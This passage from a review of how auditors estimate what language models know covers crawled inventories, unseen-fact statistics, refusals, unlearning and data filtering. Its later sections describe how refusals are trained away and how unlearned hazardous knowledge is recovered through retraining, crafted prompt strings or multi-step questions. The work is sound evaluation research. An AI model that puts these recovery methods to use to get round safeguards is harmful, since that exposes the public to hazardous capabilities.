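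All of these methods test items that somebody has already listed. A probe scores the answers it receives and can't supply new ones, so the probe in *Inside-Out* could rank "Volvo Buses" first only because the researchers had added it. Belinkov counts the need to decide in advance what to look for among the basic limits of probes. He mentions one attempt to avoid this by grouping internal states automatically, which found some new categories, but they were broad types of thing rather than individual facts. These methods are therefore fully subject to availability bias. A probe could not have revealed the store of 18th-century species names that a crawl of GPT-4.1 found, because nobody had thought to test for them.

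The methods also require access that most outsiders lack. Scoring answers by likelihood requires the model's probabilities for text the tester chooses, and a probe requires the model's internal activity. Outsiders can get both from open-weight models, but for most leading commercial models they would need the developer's help. Researchers also use probes on models that may be concealing what they know, where written answers are least reliable.

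A failed test is weak evidence that the knowledge is absent, because a probe that was more complex, trained on different data or applied to another layer might have found it. Belinkov notes that researchers have sometimes taken a probe's low accuracy to mean that a model doesn't contain the information. Gekhman and colleagues needed only one successful probe to show that hidden knowledge exists, and left the search for better probes to others. Their tests covered only facts with short answers, as did LAMA and the lists of examples. Practical know-how, such as how to tune a piano, can rarely be expressed as a short answer that software can rank against alternatives.

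## Estimating what an inventory misses

An auditor needs to estimate how much the inventory has left out before claiming that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. Nobody has a complete list of a large model's knowledge to compare the inventory with, so the estimate has to come from the inventory itself. The simplest check is to run the same crawl again and see what changes.

### Crawls that finish and crawls that don't

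Giordano and Razniewski ran ten crawls of GPT-4.1-mini on each of three subjects: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. Every run on a subject used the same prompt and starting name. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero. In principle this should make the runs on each subject identical, but commercial models still vary slightly from one request to the next.

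All 30 runs finished, meaning the queue of names ran empty. Crawls in other languages were less dependable. The researchers crawled Babylon once in each of ten languages, and seven crawls finished. They stopped the other three, in Italian, German and French, after 96 hours. These crawls kept producing slightly different names for things already on the list, such as "Elam's government" and "Elam's government during the Babylonian period".

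Whether a crawl finishes also depends on the model, and a crawl that never ends doesn't show that the model knows a great deal. Of five models that the researchers ran on their own computers, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished the Babylon crawl in about an hour, while Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B never finished. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 entities (named things), compared with 737 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 4 Scout's entities included invented catalogue numbers and Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name, and the program counted each longer version as a new entity.

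### How much two runs have in common

To compare runs, Giordano and Razniewski used Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

In their example, one run produces Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another produces Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The lists contain four different names and share one, so J is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. This understates the overlap, since both runs found the temple, so the researchers also used embeddings to count close matches. Two of the three names in the first list and both names in the second then have a match, an average of 83%.

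| Subject | Entities per run | Jaccard similarity | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | 61% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | 69% |

Two lists of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 share about half their entries. The Babylon runs were all of similar size, so an auditor who looked only at the totals would have missed that their contents differed. Starting from a different name or raising the temperature to 1 barely changed the similarity.

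Well-known entities were more repeatable. The similarity was 0.51 for Babylonian entities in the top quarter by number of Wikidata statements and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata. The missing group probably includes made-up entities and odd phrasings as well as obscure facts.

The researchers also looked at 20 entities that the first Babylon run had found and the second had not. Five were in the second run under slightly different names. Ten were missing because the second crawl never reached the entity that had led to them in the first, and the other five because of a missing relation or a different classification. None of these reasons implies that the model had lost the knowledge between runs. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, had the same seven triples in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight.

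### Combining runs

Pooling the ten Babylon runs shows how little of the total a single run contained:

| Found in at least | Triples |
|---|---|
| 1 run | 53,320 |
| 2 runs | 20,859 |
| 3 runs | 12,738 |
| 5 runs | 6,532 |
| 10 runs | 1,160 |

An average run had 11,671 triples, or 22% of the pool. Rewording makes this percentage too low, but it probably isn't the main reason it is so small. Of the 1,060 entities in the first run with no exact match in the second, only 152 had a close match.

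Giordano and Razniewski recommend ensembling, or keeping only the items that appear in several runs. When they kept the entities common to three runs, the share of close matches between the resulting lists rose from 58% to 75%. For their published inventories, they kept triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. This is a sensible way to produce a stable reference work, but a poor choice for a safety audit, because it discards 76% of the Babylon triples, including everything about the Celestial Bull. An auditor looking for dangerous knowledge would do better to keep every item and record how many runs produced it.

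Repeating a single request has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 triples in each of 52 runs and about 38 in each of another 32, and ten runs produced output that the software couldn't read. The 52 shorter answers contained 79 different triples in total, so each answer held about a quarter of what the group produced. These answers overlapped by 0.67 on average, much more than whole crawls do, where one missing name can remove everything that would have followed from it.

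### Other models and other languages

Saeed and Razniewski compared the encyclopedias that GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote from memory. Each encyclopedia started from Vannevar Bush, and the comparison used its first 120,000 articles. Only 20,417 subjects, 7.3% of the combined list, appeared in all three. Wikipedia covered 94% of these shared subjects, compared with 71–72% of the subjects sampled from each model separately, so the models agreed mostly on famous things.

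The small overlap is surely due in part to real differences in what the models know, which is how Saeed and Razniewski interpret it. But the crawls stopped long before they ran out of names, so a model may know subjects that its crawl didn't reach. A fair test would compare this overlap with the overlap between repeated runs of a single model at the same scale. In the Babylon experiments, the Jaccard similarity across the three models that finished was 0.27, not far below the 0.33 for repeated runs of GPT-4.1-mini, so much of the disagreement between inventories may come from the method.

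Changing the language has a larger effect. After the researchers translated the Babylon entities into English, the similarity between languages was only 0.06. Translation introduces mismatches, but close matches also fell, from 58% to 28%. When Giordano and colleagues used GPTKB Studio to crawl Gemma 4 26B's knowledge of San Francisco, the model produced 63,900 facts in Spanish and 51,200 in English. Chance could explain part of the difference, since they ran only one crawl in each language. Still, an auditor can't assume that a model will state the most facts in English, even about an American city.

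### Estimating the chance of something new

Comparing runs shows that an inventory is incomplete, but not by how much. Ecologists have long faced the same difficulty. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes a zoologist on an island who records the species of each animal she sees and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found an answer during their wartime codebreaking, and Good later published it with Turing's permission, according to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*. Their estimate is

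chance that the next observation is new ≈ items seen exactly once ÷ observations

If the zoologist has seen 1,000 animals, and 120 of them were each the only one seen of its species, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 12%. We can see why by removing one of the 1,000 sightings at random and treating it as the next one. It would be new only if no other sighting was of the same species, which is true of 120 sightings. With a sample of this size, the typical error is at most about three percentage points.

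The ten Babylon runs produced 116,708 triples, counting repeats, and 32,461 of them appeared in only one run. By the formula, about 28% of the triples in an eleventh run would probably be new, at least in wording.

Statisticians call the rest of the probability (88% in the zoologist's case) the sample coverage. For a language model, this is the share of future answers that would repeat something already seen. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the idea to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. An auditor wants to know what share of the model's knowledge the inventory contains, and could mistake sample coverage for that figure. With 88% coverage, the other 12% of answers could come from 50 unseen facts or from 50,000 very rare ones. Lladser, Gouet and Reeder (2011), in *Extrapolation of Urn Models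 via Poissonization*, make the same point about microbes. A small fraction of an environment may contain a vast number of species, so any estimate of the total is highly uncertain.

An older method predicts the number of new items in a larger sample. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* explains how Good and a colleague, Toulmin, derived it by assuming that each species turns up at its own steady rate. If f₁ is the number of items seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and so on, a second sample of the same size should add

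new items ≈ f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + …

For Babylon, this predicts that another ten runs would add roughly 26,000 triples to the 53,320 already found. Predictions much further ahead are unstable because successive terms are multiplied by higher powers of the ratio of the new sample's size to the old one's. If the new sample is 100 times as large, the multipliers are 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on, with alternating signs.

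### How many theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed version of this method to language models. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They kept only answers they could match to reference works such as Wikipedia or a standard catalogue of diseases. After merging different names for the same thing, they used the number of items seen once, twice and so on to estimate how many new items would appear in 100 times as many answers.

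They counted mathematics in two ways. The narrow count included only results with "theorem" in their names, and the broad one also included lemmas, laws, conjectures and the like. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total, theorems only | Estimated total, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,645 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 2,640 |
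| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,703 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 2,410 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 203 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 293 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 478 |

The estimates changed some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 listed more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of its answers were rare. Li, Xin and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. That range depends heavily on the study's other tasks, because seven of the nine models listed more than half of their estimated total in the narrow count of theorems.

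To check the method, the researchers hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part would contain. The predictions were close, but they covered samples at most three times as large as the visible part, while the main results extrapolate by a factor of 100.

Some of those results are impossible. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have higher estimated totals for the narrow count of theorems than for the broad one, even though the broad count includes every theorem in the narrow one. Likewise, Mistral 7B's estimated total is 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for all diseases.

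The reported estimates also level off once the extrapolation factor reaches about 80. The formula guarantees this however much the model knows, so it doesn't show that the estimates are close to the true total. The smoothed version uses only the first few counts (often eight), which are the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on, and it limits their multipliers. With eight counts and a factor of 100, it adds about 7.7 for each item seen once, subtracts about 26 for each item seen twice, and adds about 52 for each item seen three times. As the factor grows, these amounts approach 8, 28 and 56, so the estimate levels off.

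The totals also depend on the request, and rose with clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature. The method put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 201 theorems and a Llama model with three billion weights at 1,331, probably because Claude kept repeating the same famous ones, not because it knew fewer. The estimate therefore measures how many different answers a model would eventually give to one prompt, which may have little to do with how much it knows. Li, Xin and colleagues add that they can count only well-defined items, and that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it.

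### When a search finds nothing

An auditor may be looking for one particular item rather than a total. If many attempts fail to produce it, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often it would appear. Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of producing the item. The chance of no hits in *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

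After 3,000 attempts without a hit, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the hit rate is below about 0.1%. If it were higher, 3,000 misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

Medical researchers often use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that this result doesn't show that the drug is free of the effect, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the same warning in its account of how drug regulators use the rule.

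For a language model, the limit applies only to the wording, language and settings used in the attempts. Earlier experiments with lists of examples and written sentences showed that changing the format alone can more than double the share of facts a model appears to know. A rate of 0.1% isn't necessarily low, either. If the true rate were one in 2,000, half the limit, people who asked 10,000 times would get the item about five times. To lower the limit to one in a million, an auditor would need three million attempts.

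A low rate is also poor evidence that a model doesn't know something. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of their questions, and for up to 9% of the questions a probe could pick out a correct answer that was not among the 1,000. Drawing more would probably have helped little. For questions about who wrote a book, the last 200 of Mistral 7B's 1,000 answers added only 0.003 to the combined probability of the answers seen. Such samples were nearly complete by the zoologist's standard, yet some lacked facts the model encoded.

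### Where the assumptions fail

These formulas assume that each observation is an independent draw from the same source. Separate requests with identical wording can come close to this if the software picks tokens at random. Items within one answer are not independent, because a model listing 20 theorems usually won't name the same one twice. The two clusters of answers about Vannevar Bush suggest that triples also tend to appear in groups. In a crawl, each request depends on earlier answers, so finding or missing one name can add or remove a whole branch. An auditor who counted every triple as an independent observation would overstate the strength of the evidence.

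Errors in the data also distort the estimate. An invented fact, or a new wording of an old one, often appears only once, and the formulas treat items seen once as a sign of more unseen knowledge. Microbiologists have a similar problem with DNA sequencing errors, which can look like rare species. Strict filtering solves this but may remove real knowledge. Li, Xin and colleagues could discard invented theorems and diseases because good catalogues of both exist, but their method then counts only what the catalogues list, and no such catalogue exists for hazardous knowledge.

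The estimate fails most seriously for facts that the questioning method cannot bring out. A zoologist who works only by day will find fewer and fewer new species, and her estimate of the chance of finding another will fall towards zero, however many species of owl live there. Similarly, if a model refuses to discuss a subject, facts about it never appear, so the estimate is the same as if the model knew nothing about the subject. The same is true of facts that the model would state only in another language or in answer to a different kind of question. For example, plain "What else?" questions stop producing new facts early, even though other questions would produce more.

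Rare items are the hardest to estimate and may matter most to an audit, because details that few documents mention could add the most to the risk. Sok and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models recall popular facts more readily than obscure ones, and the Babylon runs repeated the popular ones more reliably, so any one crawl is most likely to miss the obscure ones. Each formula also gives every item the same weight, so if a sample leaves 1% of the probability unseen, it could be missing a thousand minor film credits or the one fact the auditor was looking for.

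### Storage capacity and single facts

Some researchers have instead approached the total by measuring how much information a model can store, in bits. One bit records a choice between two equally likely options, and *n* bits record a choice among 2ⁿ. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of made-up people, with details chosen at random. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it took about 16 bits to record. Because the researchers had created the facts, they knew how much information the text contained and could work out from a model's accuracy how much it must have stored.

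Allen-Zhu and Li found that a language model can store at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter, provided that each fact appears 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the limit fell to one bit. At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

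Other experiments have produced different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which the models could only memorize, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar approach with random labels and found about 0.8. For a model with seven billion parameters, the estimates therefore range from about 5.5 billion to 25 billion bits.

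Even the right figure would only be an upper limit on what the model could store. Models store facts far less efficiently from real training text than from the clean facts used in experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with every part of useful text, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times in training.

Dividing the size of an inventory by the model's capacity gives an unreliable estimate of how complete the inventory is. Hu and colleagues calculate that their crawl of GPT-4o-mini found one triple for every 79 weights, using an outside estimate that the model has about eight billion weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on synthetic data imply that a model could store one triple for every four weights. By these figures, the crawl would have found about 5% of what the model could hold. But OpenAI hasn't published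 the model's size, many of the triples were false, and the weights also store grammar and skills. Hu and colleagues also doubt that the synthetic result carries over to real facts.

A model's capacity affects how well it recalls facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with size, closely enough to estimate the size of an unknown model to within a factor of about three. Refusals could lower a heavily safety-trained model's score by tens of percentage points, so its estimated size was only a lower bound.

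This regular relationship doesn't extend to single facts. The same paper reports that leading models recognized some researchers but not others with similar citation records. The relationship is also partly a result of how the questions were chosen. The filter removed a question as ambiguous if a weaker reference model answered it correctly and a stronger one got it wrong. Some of those questions probably were ambiguous, but others may have concerned facts that only the weaker model had learned. Such exceptions matter when an auditor asks about a particular item.

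Even if an auditor knew that a model held 14 billion bits of knowledge, give or take 1%, the 140 million bits of uncertainty would be enough to store almost nine million birth dates. Capacity can rule out knowledge only when the model is too small to hold it. A page of text, such as a recipe for sourdough bread, takes up about 24,000 bits even uncompressed, which is less than two millionths of the capacity of a model with seven billion weights. The model therefore has room for the page whether or not it learned it.

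## Knowledge that ordinary questioning does not reach

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what a more determined effort could. It includes facts that an auditor's questions never bring out. Refusals, the wording or language of the questions, or earlier training that suppressed what the model knows can make the gap large even without any deception.

### Refusals as missing data

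*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights the company published that year. The model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so an auditor would have been badly wrong to take the score as a sign of ignorance. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

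Refusals are missing data, and they do not occur at random. Developers train models to refuse questions on hazardous subjects, which are the subjects a hazard audit is meant to check. The remaining answers would represent the whole if refusals were random, but here they underrepresent hazardous knowledge. An inventory could cover railway history and Renaissance painting well and have nothing on the subject the auditor cares about.

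Auditors can at least work out how much the refusals leave open. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly, then, ignoring guesses, the share *k* that it knows lies between two limits:

(1 − r) × a ≤ k ≤ (1 − r) × a + r

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions about cheese making and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. It knows between 30 and 90 of the answers. Scoring only the questions it answered gives 75%, which is a fair estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. If the model refuses every question, the test can't show whether it knows none of the answers, all of them, or some number in between.

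*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, by Rager, Wendler and colleagues, shows that the topics models refuse differ substantially between models, so auditors would have to identify them separately for each model.

The best remedy for refusals, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, is to test a version of the model without them. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of one model with different safeguards, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. If such variants score differently on the same questions, the safeguards are the likely reason, since the underlying model is the same. SecureBio had four days before it delivered preliminary findings and 18 days before its final report, which limited how hard it could probe the model.

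Removing a model's refusals reveals only part of the knowledge that ordinary questioning misses. In the experiments on lists of examples and on repeated crawls, changes of wording and language greatly altered what models stated. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training a model to forget something in one language does not necessarily make it forget it in others. A model could therefore pass a check in English and still state the knowledge in Portuguese.

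### Unlearning as a test of absence claims

An auditor who gets no answer from a model usually can't tell whether it had the knowledge. Researchers can test this with unlearning, because they know the original model had the knowledge. If the unlearned version appears to have lost it under ordinary questioning, they can try to recover it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning had truly removed that fact, the weights would give no clue whether the right year was 1948 or 1949. In the notation of information theory,

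I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The equation means that knowing the weights after unlearning doesn't help predict the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed an indirect test.

They used sets of facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of 20th-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning when one event happened shouldn't reveal when an unrelated one did. If the model could again answer questions about the held-out events, it had probably kept those facts all along. The researchers compared it with the original model after the same retraining:

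recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for each of the three unlearning methods tested, at settings that did little damage to other knowledge. One method left most of the accuracy on the historical dates recoverable even at a strength that reduced the model's score on other material to 25%.

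The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because both scores include guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 42%. The usual correction for guessing would lower a rate of 88% to 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which may be little better than guessing. Studies that teach a model new facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining, which is the knowledge a safety audit has to assess.

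### Do newer methods remove more?

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated this test on newer methods and investigated why knowledge returns so easily. A model's internal activity varies a great deal in a few directions and only slightly in many others. They found that unlearning mostly changes activity in the few dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Their own method, MCU, targets the minor directions instead.

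These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The last column is the score on MMLU, the general exam:

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | not tested | 65.1% |
| RMU, a standard method | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
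| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Retraining restored about 90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 18% of the accuracy removed by the method in the last row, which also barely affected general knowledge. Adding MCU to RMU alone made little difference, so the improvement depends on the combination. Much of the improvement comes from CIR, an earlier technique.

The last row is the best evidence in these tests that unlearning can do more than hide knowledge, since 31.6% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But it doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. Xiao and colleagues theorize that changes in the minor directions take many more training steps to reverse, and knowledge that returns slowly is still in the model. They also argue that retraining can't reliably rebuild these directions however long it runs, but a different method might. Deeb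 and Roger had already warned that their test could miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network.

Other tests have found knowledge in unlearned models without giving the models any of the removed facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with multi-step questions. With five unlearning methods, most of the tested models revealed more of the removed knowledge on the multi-step questions. For example, a model that no longer answers who wrote *Ulysses* might still name the city where the author was born, so an audit that used only direct questions would pass the model.

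Low accuracy on ordinary questions after unlearning may even be a sign that the knowledge is easier to recover. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the methods that looked best before retraining showed the largest recovery afterwards. On Zephyr-7B, two methods had reduced accuracy on the removed subject almost to chance, and retraining raised it by 28 and 27 percentage points.

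### Recovered knowledge and new knowledge

When a model answers correctly after further training, the training may have taught it the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictional authors and a small model, Phi-1.5, that could not have known about those authors because they were invented after it was built. Training the model on some of the questions still made it significantly better at the others, presumably because it learned patterns in how the questions were written, much as models do with WMDP's answer options. In a test of unlearning, the same improvement would have looked like the return of hidden knowledge.

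Prompts can also carry information. In an earlier study, software had composed a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that recording the right option for that many questions takes

1,300 × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string could hold at most about 1,500 bits, enough in principle to contain the answers. But the software had composed it using fewer than ten questions, so it had little opportunity to encode answers to the others, unless it picked them up indirectly from the original model, which it also used. The calculation shows that the test was inconclusive, but not that the string taught the model anything.

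The most direct control is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this with their invented birthdays. They trained such a model on some of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, compared with 25% for guessing, so the training taught it almost nothing about them. They couldn't run the same control on historical dates or WMDP, because that material was already in the model's pretraining data.

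For knowledge from pretraining, the ideal comparison is a second model trained from scratch without the removed material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that researchers should compare the unlearned model with such a model on internal activity as well as answers, because answers alone can make unlearning look more successful than it was. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives both models the same further training, so that any difference between them can't come from that training alone, but it studies much simpler models that store facts as a network of links. For modern language models, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining from scratch as computationally infeasible.

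A less demanding approach is to train the model on material that doesn't contain the removed facts. Feng and colleagues cite a case in which training on five examples from outside the removed material raised a model's score on the removed subject from 29.9% to 62.4%. The model had scored 64.4% before the removal. Five examples can't supply the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that harmless further training brought back removed facts in most of the unlearned models it tested.

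Even harmless material needs a control, though. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the form of the new examples determined whether the knowledge returned. Sentences built like the removed ones but about other people or things restored it, while sentences on the same subject in a different form did not. This fits the idea that unlearning suppresses a type of answer and leaves the facts in place. But similar form also allowed Phi-1.5 to improve on authors it had never encountered, so a researcher who uses such examples still needs to know how much a model without the facts would gain.

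A general improvement in a model's abilities can also be mistaken for recovery of removed knowledge. In the TRIAGE study, unlearning damaged one model so badly that its accuracy on general questions fell to 26%. Retraining raised that figure to 55% and also raised accuracy on the removed subject by 17 points. Because the model had regained its ability to answer questions of any kind, the 17-point gain is only weak evidence about the removed knowledge in particular. Researchers can detect this problem by testing the model on unrelated subjects before and after retraining.

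*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compared the weights directly, in networks that encode logical clauses. The researchers erased a clause, then trained the network on unrelated ones. The weights moved almost straight back along the path that the erasure had taken, which is good evidence of recovery, since new learning would be unlikely to retrace that path. It is less clear how well this comparison would work in a large language model, where many facts share the same weights.

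### Leaving knowledge out of training

If data filtering keeps a model from ever learning something, there is no removed knowledge that could return. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used a list of technical terms. The stronger version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a second program read the flagged documents from the final stage and approved nearly half of them, so the stronger filter removed a good deal of harmless text. The two-step filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

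To see how long the effect would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on about 300 million tokens of text from the removed subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text instead quickly undid the main alternative safeguard but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged. This comparison is the most informative for a claim of absence, because unchanged scores are what one would expect if there was nothing to recover.

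Training on the removed subjects ran for 10,000 steps, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not very many, and took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect an attacker to find collecting good text harder than running the training, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. This protection depends on how hard the text is to obtain, which will vary by subject.

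Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing single words and phrases from training data with removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with document filtering, an unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth of the computing power. To match the largest model trained with word and phrase filtering, it would need less than one seven-thousandth. The effect grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance.

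They also measured how much further training each model needed to match the unfiltered model on medical text. The model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many training tokens as the model unlearned with RMU, but the one with documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. The second figure is a much weaker result for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues reported. Both studies found that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but they used different subjects, models and measures, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

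Filtering did little harm to other abilities in both studies. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on general tests. When Rathi and Radford filtered tokens, they found a slight loss in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and none in other sciences or the humanities. But the models were all fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs once the unfiltered version reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A leading model might lose more, or infer more of what the filter removed.

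### What a training record can support

A model can't recall an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, if nothing in its training text stated or implied it. A full record of the training text is therefore better evidence of absence than any number of unanswered questions. Because the text is finite, an auditor can search all of it for a listed item, and the result doesn't depend on how a question is worded or whether the model refuses to answer. Finding the item doesn't show that the model knows it, because models fail to learn much of what their training text contains.

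Filters miss things. If a filter catches 99% of a million documents about a subject, 10,000 remain, and in the *LMEnt* experiments models learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in the English documents it was trained on. Filtering tokens is meant to catch such fragments, but their filter also made mistakes. They found that filtering was highly sensitive to wrong labels, and that removing more text could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough.

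A search for listed items also can't find knowledge that a model puts together from permitted material. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a model's abilities in a subject without containing any knowledge of that subject. The training record therefore provides stronger evidence about specific facts that nobody could guess than about general methods and skills. Even a model trained on thoroughly filtered data can use information from the prompt or a search tool.

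The larger obstacle is that outsiders rarely see the record. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading developers that had mentioned filtering harmful material by 2025, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. A developer's public statement that it filtered its data therefore supports only a weak claim that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

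Even with published details, researchers need an unfiltered model for comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers left certain viral genomes out of the training data. Other researchers later trained it on the missing genomes and improved some of the abilities that the developers had meant to prevent. Because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2, they couldn't tell how much the filter had reduced those abilities, or whether the later training had fully restored them.

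### Worst-case tests of open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how capable an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing requests and others to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

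The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it became more capable. The retrained copy also got better at using a web browser, so its score doesn't measure only what was in the weights. It remained below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, and further training made little difference. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the retrained versions did not reach "High" capability, the company's threshold for significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm.

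An attacker can use both recovered and new knowledge, so a retraining test doesn't have to separate them. It is a good way to measure what retraining could achieve, but it doesn't reliably show what the released model knows. For example, the biology training included WMDP's own questions, so a high score afterwards would have been weak evidence that the released model already had the knowledge.

The study also suggests that a mild filter may do little. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training text by about half, yet the model performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without such a cut. Halving the text still leaves many copies of any widely repeated fact. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material entirely, but Wallace and colleagues did not test the effect of an attacker training the model on that material.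 They list this as one way they may have underestimated the worst case.

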